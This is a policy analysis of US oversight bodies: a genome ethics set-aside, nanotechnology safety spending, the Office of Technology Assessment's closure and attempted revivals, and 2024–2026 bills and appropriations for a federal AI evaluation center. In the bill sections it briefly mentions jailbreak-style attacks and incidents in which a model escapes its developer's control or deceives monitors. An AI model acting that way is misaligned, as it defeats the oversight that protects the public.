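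Each agency sets its own nanotechnology budget in consultation with the White House and Congress, and the initiative adds up the results, so no single official decides how much goes to responsible development. In FY2025, the Energy Department planned to spend $448 million on nanotechnology, none of it on responsible development. The Defense Department put in $0.5 million of its $361 million. Most of the money for responsible development came from NIH and NSF, with smaller amounts from regulators and from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers. That institute's entire $8.0 million nanotechnology budget went to this work.

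The president's FY2026 request would have cut the nanotechnology initiative's funding for responsible development by 68% from the year before, compared with 31% for the rest of the initiative. Contributions from the occupational safety institute, NIST and the Defense Department would have fallen to zero. Congress gave several science agencies more than the president requested that year, but this did not automatically restore the safety money, because the agencies still decided how to divide their nanotechnology budgets.

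The National Nanotechnology Initiative has staff who coordinate safety research. The *NNI FY21 Budget Supplement* lists a safety working group and a coordinator from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission reported $50,000 of nanotechnology spending in FY2024 and none in FY2025. The coordinator could bring agencies together but had almost no commission money to offer them.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the initiative's safety strategy in 2008 and also found the planning weak, because it lacked clear goals and a way to measure progress. The committee found that many of the projects counted as safety research were mainly about understanding or developing nanotechnology. If so, the 4% in the first row is too high. In 2012, a second committee warned that the initiative's roles in promoting nanotechnology and investigating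 its risks could conflict, and it recommended a clear separation of authority for the safety work.

The Academies' 2025 review concentrated on laboratories and equipment. In the National Science and Technology Council's summary, its six main recommendations all concern research infrastructure. One is that Congress should reauthorize the program as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

### An agency of Congress's own

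Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972, largely because Congress relied on the executive branch for advice about technologies that branch wanted to fund. Representative Chuck Mosher complained in the House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by agency experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

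A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committee chairs, the board and the director could request studies. The reports set out policy options without recommending one. OTA's appropriation grew from $2.0 million in FY1974 to $21.3 million in FY1995, when it was just under 1% of the roughly $2.4 billion appropriated for the legislative branch. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 from FY1985 on, though OTA also used many contractors. In a little over two decades, it produced about 750 reports, memoranda and other publications.

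The equal split between the parties on the board did not make the office independent at first. By 1977, the founding director had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, and appropriators had cut its budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) notes that some board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then withdrew from hiring and from choosing advisory panels, giving the director more control over the work.

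In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused one of OTA's divisions of trying to discredit President Reagan's program. Senator Jesse Helms later called OTA's work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted". OTA nevertheless kept its funding for another decade. Its separation from the executive branch seems to have helped it refuse the Pentagon's request, which an office inside the Defense Department would have found much harder to do.

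### The votes of 1995

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the Office of Technology Assessment's duties.

In June 1995, Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed to cut OTA's budget to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The House voted 228 to 201 to consider his plan in place of a Democratic amendment to save the office, AIP reported. It then rejected the plan itself by 214 to 213, according to BioWorld. Democrats objected to the way that vote had been run. The House voted again the next day and adopted the plan by 220 to 204. (The Congressional Research Service's history says only that the transfer did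 not pass, but the Senate committee report it quotes confirms that the House adopted it.)

The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) entirely, arguing that merging it with the Congressional Research Service would "substantially harm" the latter. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, led senators from both parties, including the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, in an attempt to save the office. The Senate set aside their attempt by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July to end the agency, and Congress provided $3.6 million for FY1996 to shut it down.

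Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), said the office duplicated the work of other agencies, although he also praised its professionals. The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) describes the saving from closing OTA as largely symbolic. The saving was small relative to the federal budget, but it made up about a tenth of the $200 million that the Senate committee was trying to cut from the legislative branch.

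Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) instead attributes OTA's closure to its neutrality, which made it few enemies but failed to build a constituency. It suggests that OTA might have survived if it had taken sides and won one party's support. OTA's history counts against this advice. Appropriators cut its budget in the 1970s, when it looked like Kennedy's agency, and Republican suspicions of liberal bias lasted long after it closed.

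The Federation of American Scientists blames low demand from members, too few of whom ever used the office. The rules made this likely, because ordinary members had to request studies through a committee chair or the board. Many studies also took 18 months or more, so some arrived after Congress had decided. Low demand seems the most convincing explanation, partly because the votes were so close. A handful more members who relied on OTA's work might have saved part of it.

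### Thirty years of attempted revivals

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA just by appropriating money and appointing a new board. Members have repeatedly tried to reopen it.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $20m a year for OTA | No action after referral to a subcommittee |
| 2004 | $30m for an assessment center at GAO | House rejected it, 115–252 |
| 2007 | $25m a year for OTA | No committee action |
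| 2014 | $2.5m for OTA | House rejected it, 164–248 |
| 2016 | $2.5m for OTA | House rejected it, 179–223 |
| 2019 | $6m for OTA in the House's FY2020 bill | Left out of the final act |
| 2025 | 34 House Democrats requested $6m for OTA | Not funded |
| 2026 | Bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, with no sum | Introduced in late October |

Requests to fund the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) have been much smaller since 2014 than in the 2000s. The $6 million requested in 2019 was less than a fifth of OTA's FY1995 budget, adjusted for inflation. Even the smallest requests became partisan. In 2014, 217 Republicans voted against giving OTA $2.5 million and 155 Democrats voted for it, according to io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*.

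The 2019 attempt to revive OTA came closest to succeeding. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes its failure largely to a review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration. The reviewers recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead, but they had not evaluated whether to bring OTA back. One of them, Michael McCord, said they doubted that support for OTA would last because Congress had declined to revive it for 25 years.

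The 2026 bill tries to fix the demand problem. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California. If the current Congress does not pass it by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

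GAO has taken over some of OTA's work. Congress directed it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment in FY2002, and GAO had published 16 assessments by the end of 2019. That year it created a science and technology team, with plans to grow from 49 people to as many as 140. As of 2020, Congress had guided this work through committee reports and had never given GAO specific statutory authority for it. The team also depends on GAO's overall budget. In June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to that budget, according to CSRL's *OTA*, a page from an advocacy group that wants the old office back. The proposed cut did not single out technology assessment, but the team would have had trouble avoiding it.

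### What did each arrangement protect?

| | Genome ethics | Nanotechnology safety | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statutory floor since 1993 | 2003 act, with no fixed share | 1972 act, still in force |
| Yearly money | $1.6m (FY1990) to $23.5m (FY2023) | $49.1m (FY2025) | $2.0m (FY1974) to $21.3m (FY1995) |
| Share of parent | 5% of the institute's outside research budget | 2.3% | About 0.9% of legislative branch funding |
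| Who controls the work | The institute that funds genome research | Each participating agency | A director under a bipartisan board of Congress |
| Fate | Share held for three decades | Share has roughly halved | Unfunded since 1996 |

The set-aside protected genome ethics funding from the institute's own officials, who might otherwise have moved it into laboratory research in a tight year. A cut to the whole institute would still have reduced the program's funding, because the set-aside was 5% of the institute's budget. Under the same rule, responsible development in nanotechnology would have received $106 million in FY2025, more than twice what the agencies planned to spend. Agencies might have met part of that target by relabeling existing projects. The National Academies had found them doing roughly that even without a target.

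The nanotechnology category did not do much beyond revealing how little each agency spent on safety. Public figures can help a member of Congress who wants to object, but the share spent on safety fell even as the figures were published every year.

OTA's separate status kept the Pentagon and a technology's sponsors elsewhere in government from editing its reports or taking its budget for their own projects. But it was also a separate item in a small appropriations bill, so Congress could remove it without touching anything most members or their constituents wanted. The genome ethics program was harder to single out, since appropriators funded it as part of a popular medical research institute and would have had to change the law to abolish its share of the institute's budget.

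The genome program did best on funding and duration, but it may have lasted because it threatened so little. It could not stop a project or publish an official finding against one, and nobody at the institute had to follow its grantees' advice. OTA had more standing to challenge powerful agencies, and it lost all its funding. The comparison doesn't prove that a program must give up influence to keep its money. Committee rivalries and a change of party control had more to do with OTA's closure than its missile defense paper did, and the genome program's research helped shape at least one NIH policy. But a set-aside alone guarantees only that someone will do the research. To make officials respond to it, Congress would have to add a separate duty, such as a deadline for answering the findings in public, and it did not do that for genome ethics in 1993.

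## What happened to the bills that would put AI evaluation into law?

No statute establishes the federal office that evaluates AI models. OTA had a founding act, and the genome ethics program has a statutory share of its institute's budget, but the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it at NIST without a law. The executive branch has since renamed it twice. In July 2024, September 2024 and June 2026, congressional committees approved bills to establish the office by statute, but none had become law by early December 2026.

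### The bills of 2024

Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, who had opposed each other over the Endless Frontier Act's money three years earlier, introduced the first bill in April 2024. Their Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) kept the name AI Safety Institute. The institute would help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI systems. The bill also covered testbeds, public datasets, prize competitions and work on standards with allied countries.

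The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July with several amendments. One, from Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, would have barred federal agencies from requiring that AI be designed to prevent unequal effects on particular groups. Democrats who wanted the institute would have had to accept that provision or get it removed later.

The House Science Committee approved its own version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), on 11 September. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led most of the House's later work on the subject, sponsored the bill. It dropped "safety" from the office's name, making it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. But the bill's official title still included the word, in a phrase about American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems.

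In October, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year. Neither chamber voted on either bill, and Congress also left the institute out of that year's defense act. Negotiators would have had only a few weeks after the November election to agree on a name and settle the Senate's other provisions. The election also gave Republicans a reason to wait, since Donald Trump had promised to repeal the Biden executive order on AI and Cruz was about to chair the Commerce Committee. Because no member of Congress had to vote on the institute, it is hard to say which of these mattered most. Both bills expired on 3 January 2025.

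Two weeks before that deadline, Mitt Romney, who was retiring from the Senate, and four colleagues from both parties introduced another bill, the U.S. Congress's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024). It would have created a separate office in the Commerce Department. The bill came too late to pass, but the idea of a Commerce office to review models returned in 2026.

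### A new name without a new law

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department described CAISI as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

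The new description kept much of the center's technical work. The center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, and it would test whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It would also assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden flaws in them.

Lutnick did not need Congress's permission for any of this because no statute set the office's name or duties. Either of the 2024 bills would have limited his freedom to redefine its work.

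A few months later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed giving the job to the Energy Department instead. Their bill would create an evaluation program there and make testing mandatory for any developer whose systems used more than a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The same question of which agency should do the work had divided the Senate in 2021.

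### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Obernolte returned to the subject in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. Congress's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered several subjects from the 2024 Senate bill, such as testbeds, public data and "grand challenges", as well as job training, cybersecurity and research security.

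The draft kept the name CAISI and gave the center 27 duties. Some were close to its existing work, such as evaluating American and foreign models. Others were further from it, including listing high-priority occupations for AI training, examining weaknesses in the supply of computer chips, and studying how agencies could use AI against fraud.

The biggest addition was a role for CAISI in regulation. Developers of frontier models (the largest and most advanced general-purpose models) would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Private auditors, called independent verification organizations, would check whether the large developers complied and whether their plans were adequate. CAISI would license the auditors, read their reports and refer violations to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

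To pay for this, the draft authorized $100 million a year from FY2027 to FY2029. It also let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers, up to the cost of its work. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the center could spend them "without further appropriation", so part of its budget would not depend on the yearly CJS bill. The center could pay technical experts as much as the vice president's salary, and the draft set no limit on how many it could hire. Congress would have to renew the whole arrangement after three years.

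The draft's critics objected mainly to preemption, which would let the federal law override many state AI laws for three years. Few objected to the center itself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another group had already begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. The lawyer Charlie Bullock argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that preemption would make it do more harm than good. Some in the industry disliked the audits and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan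 AI regulation bill*.

### What H.R. 9363 would create

On 18 June, Obernolte put the least disputed part of the draft into a short, separate bill, the U.S. Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). His four original cosponsors included Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee. The bill contained nothing on state laws or private auditors. A replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), followed four days later.

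The substitute would keep the office at NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which leaves the acronym CAISI unchanged. The center would broadly measure risks from AI, help companies and agencies share information about those risks, and support American leadership in AI. Its most specific duties concern security. It would study attacks such as stealing a model, tampering with it or tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. It would also test whether AI poses risks to national or economic security, including by helping with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

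The substitute does not contain the word "safety", but it would have the center support voluntary standards for reliability and for interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Its list of security risks is open-ended, so a director could probably choose to test whether models evade human control.

| | June draft | H.R. 9363 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Commerce Department | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
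| Authorized | $100m a year, FY2027–29 | $20m a year, FY2027–32 |
| Fees | From auditors and large developers | None |
| Specially paid experts | No limit | At most 15 |
| Regulatory role | Licenses auditors and refers violations | None |
| Ends after | Three years | Five years |

Over the three years that both texts cover, the bill authorizes $60 million, which is 20% of the draft's $300 million. This comparison overstates the cut, because the draft's money also had to pay for licensing auditors and handling incident reports.

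The bill authorizes money for six fiscal years but would end the program five years after enactment. If the president had signed it in December 2026, the center's legal basis would have expired in December 2031, less than three months into the sixth fiscal year. Congress could fix this mismatch easily, or extend the program.

A company would decide whether to let the center test an unreleased model. The bill directs the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements but gives the center no way to demand access. One section states that the bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority."

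Under the confidentiality rules, the center needs a company's consent to publish information the company provides, and no federal, state, local or tribal government may use that information to regulate the activity it relates to. A developer could therefore share evidence of a dangerous capability without giving a regulator a new basis for action. This would make companies more willing to cooperate but limit what the government could do with what it learned. The bill does not make clear whether the center's own test results count as information the company provided.

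Publication is also optional. The director "may" release an evaluation, and must put publications through NIST's ordinary internal review where practicable. By November 2026, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The bill would not require it to resume, though the secretary would have to send Congress a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps.

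The hiring provision may contain a mistake. It allows special pay for technical experts and limits the secretary to appointing 15 people "under this subsection". But the same subsection contains the general power to hire the center's staff, so a strict reading could limit the entire center to 15 employees. The committee probably meant to limit only the specially paid experts. The last line of the substitute also uses the office's old name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in an entry for the law's table of contents.

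The bill does give the center some access to policymakers. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The bill would also allow, but not require, the secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency.

### The markup of 25 June

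The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. According to its *Full Committee Markup*, members adopted three amendments that gave the center more work but none that would have given it more resources.

| Amendment | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Develop standards for AI agents | Foster (D) | Adopted |
| Include research on explaining how models work | Foushee (D) | Adopted |
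| Assess trends in AI that does its own AI research | Whitesides (D) | Adopted |
| Add assessments of child safety | Foushee (D) | Withdrawn |
| Raise the authorization to $100m a year | Obernolte (R) | Withdrawn |
| Hire as many technical experts as needed | Obernolte (R) | Withdrawn |

The three successful amendments brought the bill closer to AI safety researchers' concerns. Whitesides's amendment, for example, concerns AI systems that could speed up their own development. Congress has often added tasks to technology programs this way. In 2022, negotiators gave NSF's technology directorate the tasks from both chambers' bills but not both budgets.

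Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, although it was twice the maximum that Congress had provided for FY2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that he then withdrew his amendment, saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He expected to have a better figure when the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin also favored more money but wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill".

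That caution may hurt the center less than it seems, because NSF's history gives little reason to expect that a larger authorization would bring a larger appropriation. The limit on experts would matter more if it became law, because NIST would have to obey it however much money Congress provided. NIST's founding act already sets a similar limit of 15, which the June draft would have repealed. Recruiting for AI evaluation is difficult on government pay, so I would rather have seen Obernolte press the amendment on the limit and drop the one about money.

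The vote was also unanimous partly because members kept some amendments out of the meeting. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, welcomed the approval of all ten bills on the agenda. But Republicans had barred some Democratic amendments from consideration, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, and Democrats who persisted would have risked losing the bills. Luz Rivas, for example, said she gave up an amendment on data centers' effects on local communities after the majority threatened to withdraw the bill it would have changed.

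Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the regulatory part of their draft into a separate bill on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. They called it the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. The bill came seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* described as surprisingly fast for Congress.

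The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules cover "very large" developers, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control would count. The U.S. Congress's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also added to the June draft incidents in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

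The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a dangerous model, including its use inside the company that made it. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules for developers' safety plans, license the private auditors and review incident reports. The under secretary would have to issue the main regulations within 180 days.

But the under secretary's position exists only in the bill's list of definitions, which tells the secretary to appoint someone. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill authorizes no appropriation for the office and gives it no special hiring authority. The office could charge fees for handling certain disclosure statements, but not the broader fees in the June draft. The bill never mentions CAISI. The essay concludes that the new office would probably be unprepared for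 its deadlines.

The missing authorization is the least serious of these gaps, because Congress can appropriate money without one. The hiring gap is harder to work around, because the office would have six months to write rules for the world's largest AI companies and would have to recruit its experts under ordinary government hiring and pay rules.

The June draft combined funding and powers, which H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act split between two offices. H.R. 9363 authorizes money for an office with no powers, while the FRONTIER Act gives powers to an office without authorizing money for it. Committee jurisdiction may be one reason for the split. Only the Science Committee, which oversees NIST, received H.R. 9363. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act first to Energy and Commerce and also to Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress passed both bills as written, the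 Commerce Department would have two AI offices and no provisions in either bill for how they should work together.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act were more interested in the auditors than in the federal office. In a press release published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supported a "competitive market" of verifiers because he said fixed rules would soon be out of date. Such a market could reduce the number of government staff needed to test models, but the government would still need people who understood the tests well enough to tell good auditors from bad ones.

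In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, called for a markup in September. He also wanted new language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Trahan later published a revised bill without the name of Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the earlier versions, though she has said the two are still talking. The original would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which removed one of the main objections to the June draft.

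### The proposals of December 2026

Two more proposals appeared in the week of 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would put into law something close to the Trump administration's current practice. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

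The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer increased its models' capabilities and require human oversight of the work. In practice, that would let it forbid fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

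| Proposal | Who would test models | Federal power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI, if the developer agrees | None | Approved by House Science in June |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | New text without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approve each advanced model before release | Introduced in the Senate |
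| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block models, limit the pace of development | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

The weakest proposal has made the most progress, partly because it is older and because committees can approve a voluntary testing program without settling any argument about regulation. The stronger proposals would also need far more staff. H.R. 9363 lets a small center choose which models to examine, while a licensing office would have to approve every advanced model before release. If Congress created such an office and funded it as poorly as most of its earlier technology promises, the office would have to delay releases or approve models without examining them closely.

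Any of these proposals that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. H.R. 9363 could still become law as part of a larger bill. The law it would amend, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, passed as a division of a defense policy act. Senate leaders were again considering a large defense package in December.

### Did the changes of name matter?

The table separates names the executive branch put into use from names Congress has only proposed. Words in quotation marks come from the bills.

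| Date | Source | Name | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Executive | AI Safety Institute | Advance the science of AI safety |
| April 2024 | Congress: S. 4178 | AI Safety Institute | Help develop voluntary practices for assessing AI |
| September 2024 | Congress: H.R. 9497 | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Lead in evaluating "robustness, resilience, and safety" |
| June 2025 | Executive | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test commercial AI and help industry develop and secure it |
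| 2 June 2026 | Congress: Obernolte–Trahan draft | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Keep the U.S. ahead, speed up secure adoption, "measure and mitigate national security risks" |
| 22 June 2026 | Congress: H.R. 9363 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | "Measure risks", share information and support U.S. leadership |
| Autumn 2026 | Executive | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Still no mission set by law |

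Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives the latest name in full and relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would start reporting to White House officials. That move could change the office's work more than its new name does.

The clearest change in Congress's wording is that "safety" was dropped from the mission. H.R. 9497's title in 2024 called for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The title of H.R. 9363 is almost the same but omits those words. Its purpose is American leadership in "research, development, and evaluation of artificial intelligence systems". The omission makes it easier for a future secretary to run the center mainly as a service to industry without breaking the law.

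However, the listed duties changed less than the titles did. The renamed center's 2025 description still covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as does H.R. 9363. Members of the House committee then added AI agents, interpretability and automated AI research to the bill, whose name does not include the word "safety". The rules on voluntary access, confidentiality and publication would affect the center's work more than any of its names.

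It is harder to tell whether the new names saved the office. The best argument that they did is that in 2025 the new administration repealed Biden's executive order on AI but renamed the institute instead of closing it. A year later, the Washington Examiner described the center as Lutnick's creation. Republicans could support the office as their own administration's project, and they voted for it unanimously in June 2026.

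But the record in Congress doesn't show that naming had much effect. The 2024 Senate bill used the word "safety" and the House bill's name avoided it, yet both stopped after getting through committee. H.R. 9363 had another new name and had also not reached the House floor by mid-September. The new name may have made the committee vote easier, but it hadn't solved the problem that stopped the earlier bills.

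Events probably did more than any change in vocabulary to revive interest in 2026. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually capable at cyberattacks. Until then, administration officials had mostly dismissed warnings about national security risks from AI and focused on overriding state safety laws.

By December, some sponsors were using the word "safety" again. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer advertised their proposal as "AI Safety Legislation", and the draft's short name is SAFE. It has attracted only one Republican so far. That could be a reaction to the name, but the draft would also put government evaluators inside private companies, which is much more to ask Republicans to accept than a word. A bill with H.R. 9363's modest powers and the original name, AI Safety Institute, would better test whether the name matters, but nobody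 in this Congress has proposed one.

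## How much has Congress given to federal AI evaluation, and what became of it?

Congress funds the center but has never authorized it. The FY2026 spending agreement let NIST use up to $10 million for the center, about half a percent of NIST's budget. In April 2026, the administration asked for more than twice that amount for FY2027, and Congress had not decided by early December. Meanwhile, the center lost two directors within months, stopped publishing its evaluations and began reporting, at least informally, to the White House.

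### Requests and appropriations

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House bill for FY2027, provides $1.0 billion for NIST's research but sets no amount for the center or for AI. Any such figure would be in the committee reports. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars and uses a dash for figures not found, including both chambers' figures for the center in every year.

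| Fiscal year and stage | The center | All NIST work on AI | NIST laboratories | NIST total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | – | – | 857.2 | 1,460.0 |
| 2025, enacted | – | 51.0 | 857.2 | 1,157.0 |
| 2026, president's request | – | – | 707.2 | 831.9 |
| 2026, House subcommittee | – | – | – | 1,280 |
| 2026, Senate committee | – | – | – | about 1,600 |
| 2026, enacted | up to 10 | at least 55 | 843.9 | 1,847.1 |
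| 2027, president's request | 27 or 28 | 73.0 | 729.2 | 853.9 |
| 2027, House committee | – | – | 725.4 | 1,299.8 |
| 2027, Senate committee draft | – | – | – | – |

The FY2026 limits on AI spending come from the statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The other AI figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and most of the agency-wide figures come from Gates and Szakal. The House subcommittee's FY2026 total comes from MeriTalk, and the Senate committee's comes from Friedman (2025), *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*.

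Congress rejected most of the president's proposed cut to NIST's laboratories in FY2026. The House committee's FY2027 bill would instead give the laboratories $3.8 million less than he requested, even though NIST as a whole would get $446 million more than he requested. All of the extra money would go to earmarks and to a program that advises small manufacturers.

The House committee wrote that bill after hearing from the center's supporters. On 21 April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations sent a letter to House appropriators (ARI, 2026). The other organizations included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday and several AI safety groups. The group asked for more money for NIST's AI work and for the center, but did not name an amount. They also described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center, although Congress had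 set it as a maximum.

The request would make AI the only research area at NIST to grow. Compared with the FY2026 budget adjusted for inflation, quantum research would lose about a third of its money and fundamental measurement science about a fifth. The center would get only about $16 million more, so its growth would not be the main cause of these cuts, which total $145 million across the laboratories. Still, supporters of the other programs could reasonably ask why the center should grow while theirs shrink.

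### Is the center's budget $10 million or $11 million?

NIST has given Congress and the public slightly different figures for its FY2027 request. Its budget submission adds $16 million to an "existing base" of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal presented an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

An inflation adjustment explains the difference between $27 million and $28 million. NIST's budget for all its AI work would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a budget hearing, divides that increase into $16.053 million for the center and $0.947 million for adjustments to the existing budget. Gates and Szakal seem to have counted the full $17.0 million as funding for the center.

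The starting point of $11 million is harder to explain, because Congress had set a maximum of $10 million. Inflation can't account for the extra $1 million, since the adjustment to NIST's AI budget was under 2%, which would add less than $0.2 million to the center's $10 million.

NIST's total for AI, $56 million, is also $1 million above the amount Congress named, which may be a clue. Congress set the $55 million as a minimum, so NIST could add to it. If NIST added $1 million and gave it to the center, that would explain both figures. The center would then have more than $10 million, but NIST could argue that the limit applied only to money within the $55 million. This is a guess, since NIST's description of the request does not explain the base.

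The discrepancy is small, but the requested increase is 145% using the figures of $11 million and $27 million, and 180% using $10 million and $28 million.

### Where NIST's extra $690 million went

Almost none of the 60% increase in NIST's FY2026 budget was available to the center.

| Part of NIST's budget | FY2025 | FY2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | $857.2m | $843.9m | –$13.3m |
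| Earmarks for research projects | 0 | $405.3m | +$405.3m |
| Earmarks for construction | 0 | $257.9m | +$257.9m |
| NIST's own buildings | $87.8m | $128.0m | +$40.2m |
| Manufacturing programs | $212.0m | $212.0m | 0 |
| Total | $1,157.0m | $1,847.1m | +$690.1m |

The two kinds of earmark came to $663.2 million, or 96% of the increase. NIST passes this money on to projects that members of Congress have chosen, so it can't spend it on testing AI models. The projects include a bioprocessing center at Kansas State University and a "Bio-Design Innovation Hub" at the Maryland Institute College of Art, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy.

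The 60% increase also depends on an unusual starting year, because the full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 contained no earmarks. NIST's FY2024 budget had included $303.0 million in earmarks. Compared with FY2024, the FY2026 total was up 27%, but laboratory funding was still down $13.3 million.

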